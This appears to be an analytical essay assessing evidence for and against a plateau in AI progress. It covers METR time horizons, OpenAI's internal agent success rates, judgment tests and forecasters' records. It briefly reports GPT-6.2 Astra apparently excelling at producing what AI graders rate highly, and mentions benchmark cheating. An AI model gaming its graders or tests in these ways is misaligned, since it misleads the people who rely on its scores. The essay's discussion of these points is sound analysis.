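In October 2026, Fithian and Drew Nguyen re-estimated the horizons. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen instead estimated this relationship from the data and found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Their method predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the best of METR's variants on all 12 scores they calculated.

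They also found that METR's repeated attempts contain less information than they seem to. If attempts at the same task were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

None of this challenges the exponential growth itself. When Fithian and Nguyen scored each model's ability on a scale that does not involve minutes, the rescaled scores matched METR's chart almost exactly. The chart therefore seems to track something real, even if "minutes" is sometimes a poor name for it. The three methods also nearly agree for the strongest models, which matter most for detecting a slowdown.

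For longer tasks, nobody knows how ability converts to time. If difficulty rises steeply between one-day and one-week tasks, horizons would grow more slowly even if models kept improving at the same rate. If difficulty barely rises over that range, horizons would grow faster without any speedup in model improvement. Human time may also be the wrong measure altogether in some fields. When METR tried it on video-understanding tasks, it was a poor predictor of which ones AI could do.

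Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and rarely punish mistakes, and that the people who set the human times were a very small and biased group drawn from METR's own circle. These are good reasons to doubt the horizon lengths but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, because the doubling time would stay the same if every human time were too long by the same proportion. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47% but barely affects the doubling time.

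In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes the trend by comparing forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how well AI completes real work. Extrapolating METR's horizons with the ECI suggests that the best model on 1 September could complete 27-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 177 times Google's internal estimate and 133 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes. When Naam compares each company's estimate with the forecast for its own models, the ratios fall to 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts.

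This is the best evidence so far that progress on real work is slower than progress on tests. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, for example because a file is missing or the instructions contradict each other. Naam himself discusses this objection. If more than a fifth of short tasks were like this, no model could reach 80%. The doubling of OpenAI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours also looks less sluggish.

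### Why a coming plateau is hard to see

Suppose that METR's horizons really do follow a logistic curve with a ceiling K. The exponential that matches the start of the curve is K × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing it by the logistic gives

exponential / logistic = 1 + e^(r(t − t₀)) = 1 / (1 − y/K).

So the gap depends only on how close the logistic curve is to its ceiling. In the example below, the ceiling is 240 hours (six working weeks), the current horizon is 12 hours, and the exponential doubles every four months.

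| Share of ceiling | Months from now | Logistic | Exponential | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 12 hours | 12.6 hours | 1.05 |
| 10% | 4 | 24 hours | 27 hours | 1.11 |
| 25% | 11 | 60 hours | 80 hours | 1.33 |
| 50% | 17 | 120 hours | 240 hours | 2 |
| 80% | 25 | 192 hours | 960 hours | 5 |

At 5% of the ceiling, the two curves differ by 5%, too little for any current test to detect. At half the ceiling they differ by a factor of two, but even that is hard to see in a single model's result. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from about half the estimate to 2.3 times the estimate. With an interval of the same proportions, a measured horizon of 120 hours would be compatible with a true horizon of 240. The data might therefore still fit an exponential when the horizon could double only once more.

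Several models together can show a slowdown earlier than one model can, because they attempt the same tasks, so some of the errors affect all of them alike and largely cancel out of the trend. In the example, the doubling time lengthens from about four months to 5.3 months at a quarter of the ceiling and to eight months at half. But METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days (3.5 to 5.3 months), even with three years of data. An estimate of a change in the latest few models would be much less certain, and a new task suite could hide the change.

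In this example, analysts probably could not confirm the slowdown until the horizon had reached a quarter to half of its ceiling. The steady growth up to November 2026 is therefore evidence against a plateau that had already begun, such as the one in Ge and colleagues' single S-curve, but it is much weaker evidence about 2028.

### Results outside fixed tests

Measures with no maximum score avoid the problem of saturated tests. Todd's preferred one is revenue. He calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Customers have little reason to pay for a model that only does well on benchmarks. But revenue reflects adoption as well as capability, since it also rises when more firms start using a model that hasn't changed.

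Open mathematical problems are a cleaner test because a model can't have memorised the answers. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had obtained a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October it published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) describes two of the most striking. One proves the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a special class of objects called CM abelian varieties. The other concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are distributed.

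Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This almost rules out errors of reasoning, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Those results, like the Navier–Stokes result, remain the company's claims until specialists have checked them.

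The zeta result establishes a region in which the zeta function has no zeros, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. Mathematicians have proved results about zero-free regions for over a century without coming close to proving the hypothesis. The November 2026 claim about the hypothesis itself should count as evidence of AI's abilities only if it passes the same checks, by Lean or by specialists.

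Even the verified proofs can't be used to calculate a growth rate. OpenAI chose which manuscripts to publish, and outsiders don't know how many problems the model attempted, so they can't calculate how often it succeeds or whether that rate is rising. The proofs do show that some models can now go beyond problems with known answers. But they come from a field in which a computer can check the work, a condition that also favours models in the coding and mathematics tests.

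## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to work that needs judgment?

Most of the evidence for fast progress comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Software can't check much of the work people are paid for, such as deciding whether an article is fair or choosing which project to fund. If training improves models only where developers can score the results, AI could plateau at work that needs judgment while it keeps improving at tasks that software can check.

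### Why training favours checkable work

A computer can test a program within seconds, at almost no cost, so a developer can collect millions of scored attempts for reinforcement learning. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and even then nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out.

Developers can instead ask people, or another AI model, to grade attempts against written criteria. But these graders make mistakes. For example, if 100 of a model's 1,000 research proposals are good, and a grader approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, it approves 90 good proposals and 270 bad ones. Three-quarters of the rewards then go to bad proposals. Training can still help, because a good proposal is three times as likely to earn a reward as a bad one. But the model also learns whatever made the bad proposals convincing, and it may improve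 at that faster than at research.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one blogger's impression, backed by mostly negative user feedback but not by a controlled test. He reports a similar contrast in *AI #196*. Anthropic used Claude to shorten its claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000, yet he finds that AI models are still remarkably bad at writing prose.

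The performance gap between checkable tasks and work that needs judgment may not last. A model that learns from programming to plan ahead, check its work and abandon a failing approach may do the same on other tasks. Researchers have to test models on tasks that need judgment to find out how much carries over, and that means paying people to grade the answers.

### METR's judgment tests

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR still found exponential growth on longer programming tasks. It also included two tests of judgment, both involving skills that AI would need to automate AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. In the other, models rated critiques of philosophical arguments and did worse than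 people.

METR concluded that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Its staff design evaluations for a living, so they were well placed to grade them. But they are a small group with particular needs, and experts who know that a proposal came from an AI may mark it down. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the new tests but said researchers need to do much more such work.

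A score of zero is also weak evidence of whether models are improving. Models can improve on a test for years before any passes, so METR's result is compatible with both a plateau in judgment and steady improvement below the level its staff would find useful. Results from a test that older models have also taken give more information about the trend.

### A test of research taste

Hall and Myers (2026) ran such a test in political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times, after reading summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading scholar in the field. Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which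 design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about an important question.

The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, and models did little better for almost two years. Starting in January 2026, nearly all new frontier models beat Snyder on design. Earlier models mostly suggested crude comparisons, for instance between states that adopted a policy and those that didn't. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected.

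The comparison somewhat favours the models, because some of Snyder's papers are decades old and he had to use data that existed, while a proposal can assume the data will be available. Even so, models improved quickly at choosing a research design, which takes judgment and which no program can score. This is evidence against a general plateau in judgment.

The models mostly failed to choose better questions, but the human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful target in a field like theirs, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. If experts can't agree on what is better, developers have no reliable target for training, and nobody can show that a model has improved. Progress on this kind of work could therefore appear to plateau for as long as the experts disagree.

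Judging experiments in AI research is a narrower skill. Hall and Myers mention a claim by a group called P-Zero that AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of a human expert. This is hard to reconcile with METR's result, but AI research experiments often produce a numerical result, whereas designing a useful new evaluation requires anticipating what future models will do.

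A large gap between structured and open-ended work had already appeared in OpenAI's FrontierScience benchmark of December 2025, which has more than 700 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style problems and 25% on the open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. But the research tasks may simply be harder, so a lack of judgment may explain only part of the 52-point gap.

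### What OpenAI's agents do at work

OpenAI has studied how its agents perform on work its researchers give them. Its report of 18 November 2026 counts a task as a success if the agent finishes it without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that both the success rates and the hours a person would have needed are estimates.

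The estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, while the rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled to 46%. OpenAI's September report also counted tasks as successes when agents completed them with help. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

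The results also varied widely by kind of work. The table combines figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rows for communication, analysis and infrastructure cover broad categories, and the others cover specific kinds of task.

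| Work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Automatic checking alone doesn't seem to explain this order. Code for running models comes last even though tests can measure whether it works and how fast it is, and communication does well even though no program can easily grade a technical explanation. The size and difficulty of the tasks probably matter as much as whether a program can check them. Watching a training run is repetitive, while code for running models has to fit into a large existing system. People may also intervene less when mistakes are hard to see, so a slightly misleading summary may pass as a success where a failed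 test would be noticed.

OpenAI warns that the rates depend on which tasks its staff give to agents, and that this choice may have changed as the models improved. If agents always completed 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 6% to 52% would raise the overall rate from 23% to 46%. Such an extreme shift is unlikely, especially among tasks of similar length. If staff now give agents harder tasks, the rates could instead understate the improvement. The figures also cover only work that people chose to delegate, and researchers are likely to keep many of the decisions that need the most judgment.

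In staff interviews, researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. In pretraining, some researchers had developed solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Staff still thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing, but one pretraining researcher doubted this advantage would last long.

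The agents are valuable even without that judgment. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep access to the best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the company was also spending money on agents. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work per day at OpenAI's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. A plateau in judgment therefore wouldn't immediately stop AI from speeding up research, because people could keep choosing the directions while agents did more of the work.

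### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam's November essay combines OpenAI's figures with similar ones from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google's description of the model's abilities and limits. He argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do because their designers choose tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the mess of real work. METR accepts part of this argument. Witkin points out that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring.

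From Naam's ratios and his estimate for the best model, one can work out the approximate horizons at 80% success:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Internal work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Estimate from benchmarks, same company's model | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 22 hours (111 times) | 17 hours (114 times) |
| Estimate from benchmarks, best model of any company | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

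*AI 2027* is a widely read 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI soon takes over its own development.

One of three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. That could explain why the ratios in the last row are about four times those in the second, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that remain when he compares each company's work with its own models. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, so outsiders can't tell whether its agents do much better on real work.

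Another objection is that the ECI, which Naam uses to estimate the benchmark horizons, may be the wrong measure. At recent rates, the index gains about 14 points a year while the horizon doubles about every four months, so overrating a model by five points roughly doubles its estimated horizon. To produce a 33-fold gap, the index would have to overrate OpenAI's model by more than 23 points, which is more than the entire 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. However, the relationship between the index and the horizon might not hold for long tasks.

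The third objection concerns tasks that nobody could complete. One can test it roughly by fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale):

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figure for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes, and if a fifth were, it would be 44. Impossible tasks could explain a factor of almost three in Naam's 33-fold gap, which would reduce it to about 12-fold.

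Part of the remaining gap may come from how OpenAI and METR measure task length. An OpenAI researcher who knows the company's code will finish a task sooner than an outsider hired by METR, so the same task counts as shorter at OpenAI. OpenAI also counts any intervention as a failure, even if the researcher stepped in only to save time. But several such differences would have to combine to close the gap, so Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long agents can work reliably on their own in a company.

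His claim about growth is weaker. On this rough calculation, the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, which supports him. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, only a little slower than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon depends much more on the slope of the curve than the 50% horizon does. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly have changed. Two success rates are too few to show which trend is right, and a change in the tasks that staff delegated could distort both.

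METR has acknowledged a related weakness in its assessment of Anthropic. It warned, according to Infobae, that the index behind the estimated doubling of progress measures easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. Ajeya Cotra of METR is much more worried than Naam about rapid self-improvement, but she too thinks the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam wants Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has released.

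### Reliability over many steps

A model can be good at every part of a job and still rarely finish it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for single steps. Even rare mistakes add up over a long task unless the agent repairs them. If mistakes occur independently and the agent notices and repairs a share c of them, its chance of completing 20 steps that depend on one another is

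(1 − e × (1 − c))^20,

where e is the chance of a mistake on each step.

| Success per step | No repair | Half of mistakes repaired | Nine-tenths repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs nine-tenths of its mistakes does better than one that gets 99% right and repairs none. Repair matters more on longer tasks. Over 200 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right succeeds 13% of the time without repair, but 82% of the time if it repairs nine-tenths of its mistakes.

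An agent can fix a mistake only if it notices it. In programming, a failed test or an error message often reveals the mistake at once. An agent that misjudges what a client wants in step three may not find out until the client rejects the finished work. An agent that is equally skilled at single steps in both kinds of work can therefore have very different success rates, for example 90% in checkable work and 36% elsewhere. Lack of feedback may explain some of this gap, and an organisation could narrow it by having someone review the agent's work at a few important points.

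Reviewing an AI agent's work takes staff time, and the reviewer has to be able to spot the mistakes. OpenAI's researchers report that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious errors. Whether those errors get fixed depends on how carefully people check.

### Critics of the current approach

Some prominent researchers think the problem is more fundamental than missing feedback. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that he and other sceptics object partly to how these models learn. People can learn from little experience. For example, a learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours before getting a licence, while Waymo's self-driving system,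 which isn't a language model, has covered over 200 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is more than 130,000 times as many hours. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has already spent years learning to see and move, and Waymo didn't need all those miles to become competent.

Learning from little experience matters most for work that needs judgment. A system that needs a million scored attempts can learn to program, because a computer can run and score each attempt quickly, but it can't learn to run a company that way, because nobody can run a million companies to see which decisions worked. Developers also usually stop updating a language model's parameters after training, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as an employee would. If the critics are right, judgment could plateau while performance on checkable tasks continued to rise.

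LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Instead of predicting the next token, as a language model does, a JEPA system compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts how that summary will change, ignoring details that don't matter. Such a system could serve as a world model, which predicts the result of each action. LeCun wants to combine it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences, and that could use the world model to simulate actions before choosing one. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 has moved objects it had never seen. So far, though, such planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks, and LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is new.

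Ilya Sutskever, by contrast, expects larger models to be insufficient without new ideas. He calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Events since then fit this fairly well, although the new ideas have improved large language models, not replaced them. Reasoning models brought much of the progress after 2024, and OpenAI credits the recent improvement in its pretraining to long-term research as well as more compute.

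In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus recalls arguing in 2022 that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and that the field would need new architectures. In spring 2026 he wrote that scaling still hadn't produced AGI. Altman had said there was probably another architecture to find that would be as big an advance as the transformer was over the LSTM, and Marcus read this as a concession. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But his remark about a new architecture doesn't concede that current models must fall short, because he could believe a better design exists and still expect the present one to achieve a great deal.

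Progress since then has been harder to reconcile with the stronger versions of this criticism. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath does little to answer the argument about judgment, because the benchmark's answers can be checked. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant, because players have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles by trying things. It suggests that language models can learn something new from limited experience, at least where the puzzle gives clear feedback. Hall and Myers' results on research design are also evidence against the stronger criticism, and they didn't rely on automatic scoring. The narrower claim that scaling alone is insufficient could still be true, since developers changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

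Defenders of the current approach answer that scaling keeps working and that there is little hard evidence it will soon stop. Language models might therefore reach general ability before any alternative is ready. Frontier companies are also building their own world models, and Altman suggested using AI to help look for the next architecture.

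## What do forecasters expect, and how have their earlier forecasts fared?

Surveys of AI forecasters rarely ask whether progress will plateau. Most ask when AI will reach some milestone, and the medians of the best-known forecasts range from 2028 to 2116. A late date alone doesn't show that a forecaster expects progress to slow or stop, because the milestone may just be demanding.

### The main forecasts

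Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. It forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model.

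That model relied on METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up developers. The forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has questions on two milestones. "Weakly general AI" requires one system to pass several tests, including a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), school mathematics and an old video game. "General AI" requires a system to pass a harder Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things.

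The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who have forecast other questions unusually well. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their estimates of when AI will outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when they could do so in every occupation.

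In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+" for AI progress, because he thought the easy gains from reinforcement learning would run out.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date made | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | none stated | April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | none | July 2026 | August 2028 |
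| Metaculus | General AI | none | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| FRI superforecasters | Better than top professionals at all non-physical work | arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| FRI experts | Same | arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | science continues without major disruption | late 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | same | late 2023 | 2116 |
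| Ord | Appreciable slowing of AI progress | none stated | 2026 | from 2027 (not a median) |

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

The two AI Impacts medians are 69 years apart, although AI Impacts assigned the questions at random to researchers from the same group. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation soon afterwards. Most of the gap must therefore come from the wording. People may think of a few typical tasks when asked about tasks, and of a surgeon's or judge's whole job when asked about occupations.

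Forecast dates also depend on the conditions attached to them. FRI's experts gave a median 80% chance that AI would reach their milestone before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Together, these figures suggest about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), so the median without that assumption would be later. The remaining 20% is the closest these surveys come to a forecast of a plateau, but it also covers wars, bans and experts never agreeing that AI had met such a strict definition.

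The effect of a stricter definition depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours. That horizon must double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and nearly 14 times to reach 200,000 hours, a century of work.

| Belief about progress | Time to 2,000 hours | Time to 200,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 2.3 years | 4.5 years |
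| Doubles every 12 months | 7 years | 13.6 years |
| Levels off at 240 hours | never | never |

Requiring AI to complete tasks a hundred times as long adds only about two years to the forecast of someone who expects fast exponential growth, but almost seven to the forecast of someone who expects a slowdown. Two people who agree about what AI can do today can therefore give forecasts a decade apart, and agreeing on a definition would resolve only part of the difference.

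Ajeya Cotra's essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* suggests that the longest tasks might add less time than this calculation implies. Teams routinely split a year-long project into smaller jobs, though several people can't usefully share the debugging of one error. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project and assign pieces of it to others, and the system could then keep working on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that no worker needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task.

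The surveys also differ in age. AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey a year before the first reasoning models came out. The median forecast for when AI could do every task had already moved from 2060 in its 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. The 2047 figure is therefore not a reliable guide to what AI researchers think in late 2026.

### What expert bodies say about a plateau

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats several paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or plateau because data or energy runs short, continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. This range is too wide to guide decisions that depend on which path is most likely, but it means governments shouldn't plan for only one.

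In a Guardian interview quoted in Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Bengio saw a "clear possibility" that developers would meet an unforeseen difficulty and not solve it quickly. But he called this an unlikely "minority scenario" and expected advances to continue. He gave no probability, and the obstacle he described might be temporary.

He also warned that a stall could cause a financial crash, because people investing trillions expect regular advances. If investors withdrew after a disappointing year, a brief technical problem could last longer, because developers would have less money for the experiments that might get round it.

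Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, told The Guardian that AI could justify large investments by changing advertising, search and software, even if it never matched human intelligence. He compared AI spending with the oil and gas industry's roughly $600 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone now plan to spend more than that in 2026, so his comparison is less reassuring than it was.

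In November 2026, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its third five-yearly report. The 12-person panel, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, attributes the main advances in generative AI since 2021 to scaling, the use of ever more compute and data. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel thinks this approach is running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models has become too expensive. It expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time spent on reasoning.

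The panel is predicting a change of method, which need not slow progress in capability, though some press coverage took the forecast to mean that scaling is "running out of road". Developers began shifting towards reasoning in 2024, and progress sped up. The panel also warns that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the present pace continues (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

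The panel's argument about data is stronger for the rest of the decade than for 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining was still improving quickly. Its argument about cost depends on what customers will pay. The panel finds no clear effect of AI in economic statistics or companies' returns, and concludes that "AI is not yet paying its way." If that continues, AI developers could run short of money before they run short of data.

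The panel writes that "this report will be out of date by the time you read it", and Smith notes that the panel admits few people in 2021 predicted where AI would be now. Many had believed that mathematics, software development and the creative industries were beyond AI's reach.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks for June 2022. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, but the best model solved 50.3%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%.

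FRI found the same kind of error in a tournament it ran in 2022. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecast, but both groups had also thought it unlikely that models would reach the scores they later did on MATH and MMLU. The experts did better than the superforecasters, which suggests that knowledge of the field helped.

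In 2026, FRI judged from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress, even after these misses.

Cotra's failed forecast is more instructive because she did extrapolate. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her estimate to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. She put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40.

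By early March she thought the 24-hour forecast was far too low. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's public chart stops at Mythos Preview, so it can't show which forecast was better. Both her view that the first forecast failed and her new figure therefore rest partly on judgment, though she based that judgment on many more successes than she had expected so early in the year.

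### Forecasts that were too bold

Overconfident forecasts about AI go back decades. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when AI would reach human level. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of amateurs and those that had already failed.

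*AI 2027* is a more useful test because it made detailed, dated predictions. It predicted that a model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models had reached about 75% by then. However, OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even a very good model could therefore have struggled to reach 85% without cheating.

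When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI matching the best human coders in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 35 months and happen around March 2028. This is only a year later than in the scenario, and close to Kokotajlo's current median for the Automated Coder.

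The scenario looks much worse in Naam's comparison with real work, where its time horizons were more than 100 times the companies' own estimates.

Although forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, those in a 2025 METR experiment overestimated how much AI would help programmers at work. Sixteen experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economics experts predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR's later data suggested that newer ones probably do save time.

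### Extrapolating a trend and predicting its end

Cotra's case shows how much an extrapolation depends on the period it is based on. METR has measured three doubling times from the same series. Applied to Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon in November 2025, they give very different horizons for the end of 2026.

| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 21 hours |
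| Since 2023 | 131 days | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 113 hours |

A trend fitted to a long period averages out noise but reacts slowly when the pace changes, while a few unusual models can distort one fitted to a short period. Cotra's forecast stayed close to the long-run trend in January and moved close to the shortest-run trend in March. None of these trend lines levels off, so she could not have used any of them to predict when growth would end.

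The age of a trend gives some guidance on that. Suppose that growth has the same unknown chance of ending each year and that, before seeing any data, every value of that chance seems equally likely. After n years of growth, the probability that it lasts another m years is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

METR's series covers about seven years. The formula gives an 89% chance that growth lasts one more year, 67% that it lasts until the end of 2030 and 36% that it lasts until the end of 2040. It uses no information about chips, money or algorithms, so these figures are a starting point, not a forecast. Still, they show how someone can reasonably expect the trend to last another year but doubt that it will last another 14. An end to growth here means any lasting end, at whatever level of capability it happens.

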